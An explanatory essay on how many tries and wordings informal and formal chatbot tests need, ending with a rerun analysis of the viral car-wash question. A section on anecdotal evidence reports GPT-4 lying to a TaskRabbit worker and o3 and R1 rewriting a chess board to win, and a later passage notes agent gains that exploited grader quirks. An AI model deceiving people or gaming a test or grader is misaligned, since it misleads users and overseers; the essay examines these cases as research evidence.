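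A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the user leaves out part of the conversation. For example, they could tell a chatbot to answer the next question as a conspiracy theorist would, then capture only the question and the answer. Even a screenshot of the whole conversation usually wouldn't show the user's custom instructions.

A screenshot is limited evidence because it could be faked. A single authentic answer would prove that the model sometimes gives that answer. But if there were a 5% chance that someone would fake the screenshot even if the model never gave the answer, seeing the screenshot could raise the odds that the model sometimes gives it, rather than never, by at most a factor of 20.

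### Anecdotes in AI research

Published research can have the same problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises studies of AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Its first complaint is that too much of the evidence is anecdotal. It also criticises missing control conditions and vague theories, and compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

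The most famous ape anecdote concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. Summerfield and colleagues object that ape-language researchers recorded the most impressive feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. With 132 signs there are more than 17,000 ordered pairs, and many would seem clever if signed near the right object. An observer who records only the clever pairs will collect many examples even if the ape signs at random.

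The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. Unlike his colleagues, he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. The records fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim kept signing until he got what he wanted. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

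Summerfield and colleagues see a modern counterpart in a story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

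In another of their examples, a study of models playing chess against a strong program reported that models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" hacked the game, but o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and R1 in 8%. One transcript of cheating from each model would have made them look equally prone to it.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough for someone worried about the worst case. They reply that nobody can tell a tendency from an accident without repetition. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have made an honest mistake, but a pattern of wrong calls suggests cheating.

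This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, at least for some purposes. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often want to know whether a failure is possible at all, and a single authentic case can settle that. How much one case shows depends on how easily the behaviour could arise by accident. A false statement might be an ordinary error, but a long, coherent plan to deceive someone is much harder to explain that way.

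Another objection is that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. This seems right as a rule for deciding what to believe, but a government could still reasonably take precautions against a disaster it thinks is improbable.

They concede more to the objection that AI moves too fast for slow, careful studies. They write that the analogy with apes fails there and that an early, rougher report is sometimes worthwhile. But the need for speed is a better excuse for omitting a control condition than a count, because a researcher can often run a prompt a hundred times and save every answer automatically, whereas Terrace had to pore over hours of videotape.

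Summerfield and colleagues' critique itself relies on selected papers. They acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every study, and they don't count how many studies have each fault. Their examples show that the problems exist in well-known work, but not how common they are across the field.

### What restores the weight

Stating the number of tries can matter more than the example itself. If the user who regenerates an answer until it is bizarre posts only the screenshot, it slightly favours a 50% rate of bizarre answers over a 5% rate. If he truthfully adds that the first 16 answers were normal and this was the 17th, the evidence favours 5% by nearly 2,900 to 1.

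Fixing the prompts in advance prevents a tester from choosing them for their results. If the tester with ten prompts had publicly named one of them beforehand and promised to report the outcome either way, her contrast would have had its full ratio of 2.7. Researchers do something similar when they pre-register a study by publishing the plan before they collect the data, though this only works if they also publish the disappointing results.

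A full transcript lets readers look for hints in the prompt, earlier messages that changed the task, and answers that the tester graded too harshly. Many chat apps can create a public link to a conversation, which is harder to fake than a screenshot. But the link doesn't show the conversations that the user chose not to share.

Even when every tester is honest, the audience still selects which results to share. If 10,000 people each choose one prompt in advance, run it five times on each of two models, A and B, that both pass 70% of the time, and post all their results, about four of them will report that A passed every try and B failed every try. Those posts will be accurate, but they are also the most likely to spread.

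The remedy is for someone else to rerun the prompt after the post has spread, deciding beforehand how many tries to make and counting all of them. Replies under the post are a poor substitute, because people who get the same striking answer may be more eager to say so. The reruns will be a fair sample of how the model now handles that wording, though someone still chose the wording because of what it once produced.

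## How many tries and wordings an informal test needs

A tester who reports every result can still run a test that is too small to show anything. The number of tries she needs depends on how large a difference she wants to detect and on whether she is comparing success rates for one wording, one question across many wordings, or a kind of task.

### One prompt, typed the same way every time

In the simplest case, a tester sends one exact prompt to two models, n times each, and compares their success rates for that wording. She first has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of finding a "difference" between two equally good models, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and they usually aim for 80%. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of tries she needs per model is roughly:

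$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve for 5% significance and 80% power. The formula squares the gap between the models, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tries.

| True success rates for the wording | Tries per model |
| --- | --- |
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
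| 80% and 70% | 291 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,248 |

Few informal tests come close to these numbers. With five tries per model, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a true difference between rates of 80% and 60% only about 3% of the time.

That standard is too strict for someone who only wants to choose a chatbot and won't lose much by choosing wrongly. Suppose she picks whichever model succeeds more often and tosses a coin if they tie. If the models' true success rates are 80% and 60%, she will pick the better one 60% of the time after one try each, 75% of the time after five and about 92% of the time after twenty. The larger numbers in the table are for someone who wants to tell other people that one model is better.

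The formula assumes that the observed success rates follow bell curves, which is a poor approximation for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If one model always succeeds and the other always fails, the formula gives zero as the number of tries needed, because neither model's results vary. Even three tries each would not be enough. If two equally good models had three successes between them in six tries, all three would belong to the same model one time in ten. With four tries each and four successes in total, that chance falls to 1 in 35, which is below 5%.

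Fisher's exact test counts possible arrangements in this way. With 17 tries per model, it has only 63% power to detect a difference between 90% and 50%, and a standard correction for small samples raises the number of tries needed per model to about 25. For 80% against 60%, the correction raises that number from 79 to about 90.

Learning how a single model usually responds can take fewer tries. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) drew smaller samples from 20 answers that a small Llama model gave to each prompt in a safety test. A single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. Estimating the success rate takes more tries. At a true rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way after 20 tries and about 10 after 100. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each of its data science prompts about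 100 times for a similar purpose.

Some testers read two answers side by side and choose the one they prefer. If the models are equally good, each should win half the comparisons. If one model's true win rate is w, the number of comparisons needed is:

$$n = \frac{\left(0.98+0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}\right)^2}{(w-0.5)^2}$$

That comes to 47 comparisons for a win rate of 70%, 194 for 60% and 783 for 55%, not counting ties. A slight preference for one chatbot over another is therefore very hard to establish by hand.

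### Several wordings of one question

Suppose a tester writes m wordings of a question, chosen as if at random from the ones people use, and tries each k times. Let p be the model's success rate for the question over all wordings. A single try of a random wording has a variance of p(1 − p). Part of this, which we can call S, comes from differences in success rate between wordings, and the rest comes from sampling randomness. Using m wordings divides the first part by m, and making mk tries divides the second by mk:

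$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{S}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)-S}{mk}$$

Now let r be the share of the variance due to wording, which is S divided by p(1 − p). The formula becomes:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big[1+(k-1)r\big]$$

With mk completely independent tries, the variance would be p(1 − p)/(mk). The tester's tries are therefore worth fewer independent ones, and their number is the effective sample size:

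$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If r is 0, wording makes no difference and every try counts as an independent observation. If r is 1, the wording determines the result, so repeating the same wording adds no information.

Faghih and colleagues don't calculate r, but we can estimate it from their disagreement rates for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, which were 6.6% with the same wording and 17.2% with different ones. Only the second rate includes the effect of wording, so r is about 1 − 6.6/17.2, or 0.62. At that value, 20 tries of one wording are worth about 1.6 independent wordings. More tries would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size for one wording can't exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.6.

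The next table shows what 20 tries are worth when the tester spreads them differently.

| How the tester spreads 20 tries | Worth if r is 0.1 | Worth if r is 0.62 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 wording, 20 tries | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 wordings, 5 tries each | 14.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 wordings, 2 tries each | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 20 wordings, 1 try each | 20 | 20 |

The value of 0.62 comes from one small model on one benchmark, so it is only an example. It will probably be higher at temperature 0. Faghih and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

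A tester can also estimate r from her own results. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which ran five paraphrases 100 times each, measured how much the success rates varied between paraphrases and subtracted the variation that sampling alone would cause. Suppose a model gets ten tries at each of five wordings and succeeds 9, 8, 4, 7 and 2 times. The variance of those five rates is 0.085. The average rate is 60%, so sampling alone would contribute about 0.6 × 0.4/10, or 0.024. Dividing the remaining 0.061 by 0.6 × 0.4 gives an r of about 0.25. The 50 tries then provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, though an estimate of r from five wordings is very rough.

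The earlier table of sample sizes still applies if "tries" means effective tries. To tell 80% from 60% across wordings, a tester needs 79 wordings tried once on each model or, if r is 0.62, 64 wordings tried twice. At that r, five wordings are never enough, because they are equivalent to at most eight independent tries however often the tester repeats them. Few people will write 79 paraphrases of a question, but trying even ten wordings once each gives more information about the question than trying one wording ten times.

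In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find how many random rewordings of the prompts a whole benchmark needs. They ran a reference model on 100 rewordings and treated the results for the full set as the truth. They then looked for the smallest random subset whose average and variance would fall within 0.01 of the full set's, with 90% confidence. The answer depended on both the model and the benchmark. However, the number for a small Llama model was a safe upper limit for a larger one, which suggests that a tester can work out the number on a small model first. The method will underestimate the number needed if it is anywhere near 100, because a subset that large must match the full set almost perfectly. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) applied the approach to 222 questions about literature and language, with up to ten versions of each.

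Testing every question in every wording can take more runs than necessary. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues estimated how models' MMLU scores vary across 100 prompt templates, using only as many runs as it would take to test two templates in full. They gave each template a quality score and each question a difficulty score, and modelled the chance of a correct answer as depending on the difference between the two. This let them predict the results of combinations they hadn't run. They also spread the runs evenly by always choosing next from the templates and questions with the fewest runs so far.

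The simplest version of this model assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. That assumption is plausible for instructions placed around a question, but less so for paraphrases of the question itself. Forty tries are also too few to fit such a model well, though an informal tester can still copy the practice of spreading tries evenly.

### Forty tries and three possible questions

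To judge how well a model does a kind of task, the tester also has to sample different tasks. If she uses t tasks, m wordings of each and k tries per wording, the variance of her average is the sum of three parts: the variance between tasks divided by t, the variance between wordings divided by tm, and the variance from sampling divided by tmk. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* applies to AI, uses the same idea. Researchers first estimate each variance, then use the estimates to plan the test.

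Suppose that differences between tasks account for 40% of the variance, wording for 25% and sampling for 35%. These shares are invented to illustrate how much the information from 40 tries per model can depend on how the tries are divided among tasks, wordings and repeated samples.

| How the tester spends 40 tries | Worth for one wording | Worth for one question | Worth for the kind of task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
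| 1 question, 1 wording, 40 tries | 40 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 question, 40 wordings, 1 try each | 1 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 10 questions, 4 wordings each, 1 try each | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| 40 questions, 1 wording each, 1 try each | 1 | 1 | 40 |

If Caswell wants to know how a chatbot responds to her ketchup prompt exactly as typed, she should send it 40 times. To learn how it handles that question from people in general, she should send 40 paraphrases once each. For advice about invented idioms, she should make up 40 idioms and ask about each once, varying the style of the question. With 40 independent tries per model, she would have 80% power to detect a gap between two models only if it were about 28 points or more, such as 84% against 56%.

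A tester has to repeat some prompts to find out whether a failure is due to the wording or to bad luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks, uses 136 families of tasks with four versions of each and six tries per version. The resulting 3,264 answers per model can show how reliably a model handles each version and each family. With the invented shares above, though, they would give only about as much information as 285 independent answers about the success rate on the kind of task. The paper calculates its margins of error by family, which accounts for the similarity between answers within a family.

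Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings on half of each benchmark's questions, which takes the same compute as an ordinary run of one wording on all of them. On every benchmark except the small MATH-500, this estimated the average success rate across wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy.

Treating related questions as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one set of real results, the standard error (the typical error of an average) was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when he allowed for the shared passages. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

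### Giving both models the same prompts

Testers comparing two models should usually give both the same prompts. If one model gets easier prompts, it may do better for that reason alone. Using the same prompts removes this problem and also allows a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the two models on each prompt.

Suppose a tester tries 40 different prompts once each on models A and B. Both models pass 25 and both fail 5, A alone passes 8, and B alone passes 2. Only the ten prompts on which the models differ help to show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the ten would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time, while one at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur only 2% of the time.

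Pairing saves the most tries when the models tend to fail the same prompts. Suppose A passes 80% of prompts and B passes 60%, and B never passes one that A fails. About 40 shared prompts then give 80% power, compared with 79 per model if each gets different prompts. Pairing doesn't help with repeated tries of a single prompt, because A's third try has no special connection to B's.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise in such comparisons. Question noise (he calls it data noise) arises because another equally suitable set of questions might have favoured the other model. Answer noise (prediction noise) arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Question noise would exist even if models always repeated their answers exactly. If A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and B gets 52, the lead is little evidence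 that B is better, because a different 100 questions could easily change each score by five.

Wang illustrates the savings with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and two typical models that each solve about half of them.

| Method | Smallest gap that reaches 5% significance |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers per problem | 8 points |
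| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers per problem | 2–4 points |

Pairing reduces question noise and averaging reduces answer noise, so using both helps much more than using either alone. But these gaps would only just reach significance. If the true gap were 11 points, the first method would detect it about half the time. The gap would have to be about 15 points for the method to detect it 80% of the time.

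Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that answer noise was usually larger than question noise when he paired the results. Repeating each question can therefore help a lot when the number of questions is fixed, as it is for a published benchmark. If the tester can write new questions, spreading 40 tries over 40 tasks is still better, because a new question reduces both kinds of noise and a repeat reduces only answer noise.

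Miller gives a formula for planning a paired test:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here n is the number of questions, δ is the gap to detect, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of tries per question on each model. The σ² terms are the models' answer noise for a single try, and ω² is question noise, which is how much the gap between the models' success rates varies from question to question. With no answer noise and an ω² of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions. If each model also has answer noise of 1/6, another value that Miller uses, a test with one try per question would need nearly 3,900 questions. With the same noise and 198 questions, going from one try per question to ten on each model lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

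Ten tries per question may be more than a test needs. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two tries per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number could cut it by more than two-thirds. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a project that runs 100 random questions ten times each, compares the noise from the model's varying answers with the noise from the choice of questions, and repeats questions only until the first is small next to the second.

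Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove answer noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature 0, it would always get a question right if its rate had been above 50% and always get it wrong otherwise. The average score would stay the same, but question noise would triple, and repeating the questions could no longer reduce the total noise.

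### Small gaps between agents

New AI agents often score only a few points higher than their rivals. Bjarnason and colleagues used the variation between their repeated benchmark runs to calculate how many full runs each agent needs for 80% power at 5% significance. The columns show the smallest, middle and largest standard deviations they observed between runs of the same agent.

| True improvement | Deviation of 0.7 points | Deviation of 1.5 points | Deviation of 1.8 points |
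| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

In the middle column, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs are 18,000 attempts. These figures also allow only for answer noise. That many runs are enough to show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but a claim about software problems in general would have to allow for question noise too.

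The numbers can be larger when a developer changes an agent automatically. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompts, notes or supporting code and keep the versions that score higher. Running such a method twice produces two different agents, so the difference between those agents adds to the noise in each agent's scores. If τ² is the first variance and σ² the second, the number of runs for each method is:

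$$N = 2 \times 7.85 \times \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true margin between the methods. In 171 results from nine papers, the median margin over the best competitor was 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculated that detecting such a margin would take about 5, 10, 19 or 23 runs per method, depending on which of four benchmarks the researchers used. On Terminal-Bench, the noisiest of the four, a margin of 1.2 points would take 181 runs. Only 6 of the 171 results averaged more than one run. With a single run of each of four methods on Terminal-Bench, the best method would come first just 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

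The same problem appeared within a single run, when the software had to choose between two versions of an agent's instructions. After one try of each, it picked the better version 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. People who adjust a prompt by hand and keep whichever version worked on its latest try do much the same thing, although their changes may have larger effects.

A gap far too large to be luck may still come from a fault in the grading, which more runs would not correct. When Zeng and colleagues examined some of the largest reported gains, they could typically reproduce 90% of the improvement by adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions. The sentence usually exploited a quirk in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

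### Checking whether two services run the same model

A few tries can be enough if the tester only wants to know whether two models differ, not which is better. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined whether companies that offer the same open model serve it unchanged. A company might, for example, compress the model to save money without telling its customers.

Their test takes several continuations of each prompt from both services and compares whole texts, counting how often two texts have the same character or token in the same position. If texts from the same service match more closely than texts from different services do, the services probably behave differently. The tester can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling the texts between the two groups and recalculating.

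With 25 prompts and about ten tries of each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models whose text carried a hidden watermark. It detected swaps between different models essentially every time, except within the Llama family, where the power for some pairs was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released.

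Ten tries per prompt reveal much more in this test than in a pass-or-fail test because each text contains far more information than a grade. But the result doesn't show whether a difference matters to users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that two unmodified copies of the same model could look different if they ran on different software.

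*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues for testers who can run the original model themselves. This method needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but typically 100 from the original model.

### When to stop

All these sample sizes assume the tester chooses the number of tries in advance. Many people instead keep testing until the result looks convincing, which makes false findings much more common.

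Suppose two models are equally good, and a fan of A tries new prompts on both. She counts only the prompts that exactly one model passes, and stops as soon as A is three ahead. She has a 50% chance of reaching that lead within 20 counted prompts. Stopping at a favorable result causes the same problem in formal significance tests. If a tester checks for a difference at the 5% level ten times, at evenly spaced points in a long test, and stops at the first significant result, her chance of a false finding is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if she keeps testing and checking indefinitely.

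A reader who sees the complete record can still calculate a likelihood ratio between two specific hypotheses, and the stopping rule doesn't change it. The tester's reason for stopping matters mainly because it can raise the rate of false findings in tests on equal models above 5%.

A sequential test keeps that promise while letting the tester look after every prompt. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. It uses a likelihood ratio and stopping limits that the tester sets in advance. For example, she might compare the hypothesis that A wins 70% of decisive prompts with the hypothesis that the models are equal:

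1. She starts with a ratio of 1.
2. After each win for A, she multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. After each win for B, she multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.
3. If the ratio reaches 20, she stops and concludes that A is better.
4. If it falls to 0.2, she stops and concludes that A doesn't have an advantage that large.

If the models are equal, the ratio is as likely to be multiplied by 1.4 as by 0.6, so on average it stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So the tester's chance of wrongly declaring A better is no more than 5%, however often she checks the ratio.

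This test has a power of about 80% if A really wins 70% of the time. On average, it takes just under 30 decisive prompts in that case and about 20 if the models are equal. A fixed-length test with similar error rates that looks only for an advantage for A would need nearly 40. A single run of the sequential test can take longer than average, so the tester may also want to set a maximum number of prompts and call the result inconclusive if she reaches it.

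Another possible rule is to stop once the estimate settles. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this for measuring failure rates and found little benefit beyond about 20 to 50 tries per prompt. The rule is less biased than stopping when a favourite is ahead, but an estimate can look settled too early. An unreliable model may well pass its first ten tries, and a tester who stopped there would record no failures.

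Sequential tests also depend on independent results, so a tester who wants to know which model handles a question better across wordings should use a new wording at each step. If she wants to know which model is better at a kind of task, she should use a new question at each step.

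## The car wash question: a viral comparison run again

A difference between two models holds up if the same model stays ahead in further tries by more than chance would easily explain. A tester can check this by first repeating the exact prompt and then rewording it. The difference may hold when the prompt is repeated but not when it is reworded, because a model can be very consistent on one wording and behave differently on another.

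The car wash question makes a good case study because so many people reran it in 2026. On 15 February, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a thread about the post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew 943 comments.

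All four chatbots in the original post failed, so the contrast was between chatbots and people. Others later tested more models and found differences between them.

### One try, then ten

Four days after the post, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, with results from Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service. He sent each model Kévin's question with no system prompt and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. He asked each model once, then ten more times.

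In the single run, 11 models answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk". Over the ten tries, 5 models always answered "drive", 33 never did and 15 gave both answers. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right, compared with 21% in the single run. One try per model therefore gave a good estimate of the whole group's accuracy.

The single run was less reliable for individual models. Kimi K2.5 passed it, then passed 5 of 10 repeat runs. GLM-4.7 failed it, then passed 6 of 10. Perplexity's Sonar passed it, then failed all ten.

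Sonar's first answer passed, but a tester who graded the reasoning would have failed it. The odd reasoning was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres would therefore pollute less. In the ten repeats, the reasoning was much the same, but the recommendation was to walk.

A result like Sonar's isn't surprising among so many models. If the 33 models that never passed in the ten tries each had a 3% chance of saying "drive", on average about one would pass a single run. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and Sonar had already got the answer right once, so Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to these models is too strong. Still, only 1 of the 33 passed the single run, so most of their success rates are probably very low.

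Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich places seven models above the average person, but two of them scored 8 out of 10, and a model with a true success rate of 71.5% would do at least that well 42% of the time. Each person also answered only once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got it right, and those people would probably say drive again. GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10, by contrast, comes from one model changing its answer.

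### The 462 contrasts

In the single run, 11 models passed and 42 failed, which gives 462 possible pairs of a pass and a failure. Any of these pairs could have become a post about a clever chatbot and a stupid one. Wunderlich's published scores are enough to calculate what happened to each pair, though he doesn't analyse the pairs himself.

Over the ten tries, 416 of the 462 contrasts (90%) kept their direction, 34 became ties and 12 reversed. The table groups them by the model that passed. The last column shows how many kept their direction and were significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test.

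| Model that passed the single run | Score over ten tries | Same direction | Also larger than chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10 each | 42 of 42 each | 41 of 42 each |
| GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | 8 each | 42 of 42 each | 39 of 42 each |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 42 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 41 of 42 | 32 of 42 |
| Sonar Pro | 4 | 39 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
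| Sonar | 0 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The last column adds up to 351, so 76% of the contrasts held up on repetition.

Sonar Pro stayed ahead of 39 models, but none of those leads was significant, because even 4 out of 10 against 0 out of 10 could be luck. If two equally good models had four successes between them in ten tries each, one of them would get all four 8.7% of the time. With five successes, this would happen 3.3% of the time, so Kimi K2.5's score of 5 is significantly better than a zero. Sonar Pro may well be better than the models that scored zero, but showing that would take more than ten tries each.

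So many contrasts survived because most of the models had close to a 0% or 100% chance of saying drive on this prompt. Of the 53 models, 38 gave the same answer all ten times. From the single run alone, nobody could have ruled out that every model had a 20% chance of saying drive, which would also have produced about 11 passes. In that case, only about 39% of the contrasts would have kept their direction over ten more tries.

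The 90% figure also depends heavily on Sonar, which was part of 42 of the 46 contrasts that didn't keep their direction. If Sonar had failed its first try, there would have been 430 contrasts, and 426 of them would have kept their direction.

### Changing the text around the question

Opper's test used a bare prompt. Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, Jo's own system for coaching people through job interviews, answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". To find out which part of its instructions caused this, Jo tested six set-ups on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The car wash was 100 metres away in Jo's question, instead of 50.

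| Text added to the question | Answers of "drive" |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus reasoning instructions | 17 of 20 |
| The role, reasoning instructions and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus simulated background notes | 20 of 20 |

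The reasoning instructions told the model to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. When only the role and these instructions were added to the question, the model succeeded 17 times and failed three times. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful answers, but in terms of the person in the three failures. This is consistent with how a model's early tokens affect its later ones.

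The jump from 0 to 17 and the gap between 17 and 6 are both far too large to be luck. Jo also credits the facts about the user with 10 more percentage points and the background notes with 5 more, but those gains are only two tries and one try out of 20, which chance could easily produce.

Jo's first scoring program nearly hid the effect. It looked for the words "walk" and "drive", and marked an answer as ambiguous if it contained both. Every set-up scored 0% until Jo rewrote the program to look for recommendations.

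Adding the reasoning instructions gives the model a hint, so it doesn't count as rewording the question. But the experiment shows that "Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails the car wash question" is a claim about how the model behaves in a particular context. A user whose custom instructions happened to ask for this kind of reasoning could honestly post a success.

In March, Jo (2026) tested the same reasoning instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. With a short prompt of about ten lines, the model answered "drive" in 20 of 20 runs, and in 100 of 100 in a larger check. With the same instructions inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

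Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have led the model to answer before it reasoned. In a separate manual test, one reply began with "Short answer: Walk" but ended with advice to drive. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test the long prompt with only those instructions removed, so the prompt's length or another instruction could be the cause. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the reasoning instructions, and the model might have done well on the bare question.

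The follow-up also weakens the anecdote that started the project. Jo now writes that the original "drive" answer from InterviewMate was not reproducible, even before the prompt grew so long.

### Changing the question

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried six phrasings of the car wash question on seven open models, with the distance also set at 100 metres. They placed a fixed cue after the prompt and compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, rather than collecting written answers.

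In this experiment, six of the seven models favoured walking under all six phrasings, with typical odds between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving under all six, typically by about 11 to 1, so rewording the question did not remove the contrast with the other models.

In Opper's test, however, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once in ten tries, the same score as the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Opper required models to give their reasoning as well as a choice, while Li and colleagues measured an immediate one-word answer. Some difference in procedure seems to have affected this model's answers much more than the choice among six phrasings did.

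The difference between 50 and 100 metres probably wasn't responsible. Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and none of the seven models switched its preferred answer between 10 and 100 metres. The six that favoured walking at short distances switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although driving is correct at every distance.

Even a very secure contrast between two models can reverse in a later poll. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 said drive ten times out of ten and GPT-5 Mini never did, a split that would be almost impossible if the two were equally good. Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car*, asked each model to vote once for "You should walk" or "You should drive". This time Opus 4.6 voted to walk and GPT-5 Mini voted to drive.

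One vote each is weak evidence that the two models have changed places. But Gemini 3 Flash, another model with a perfect score in February, also voted to walk. If both models with perfect scores still passed 90% of the time, they would both fail in only one of every hundred such polls. So something other than luck had probably changed, possibly the format of the question, the models' settings or the models themselves.

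The overall result was steadier than the individual votes. In that poll, 36 of the 49 models that voted chose walking. In two other polls of the same question, Opper got 37 votes out of 50 and 28 out of 44 for walking. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, where models answered freely instead of choosing from fixed options, 22 said to walk and 12 said to drive. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the 22, though it had voted to drive in the first of these polls.

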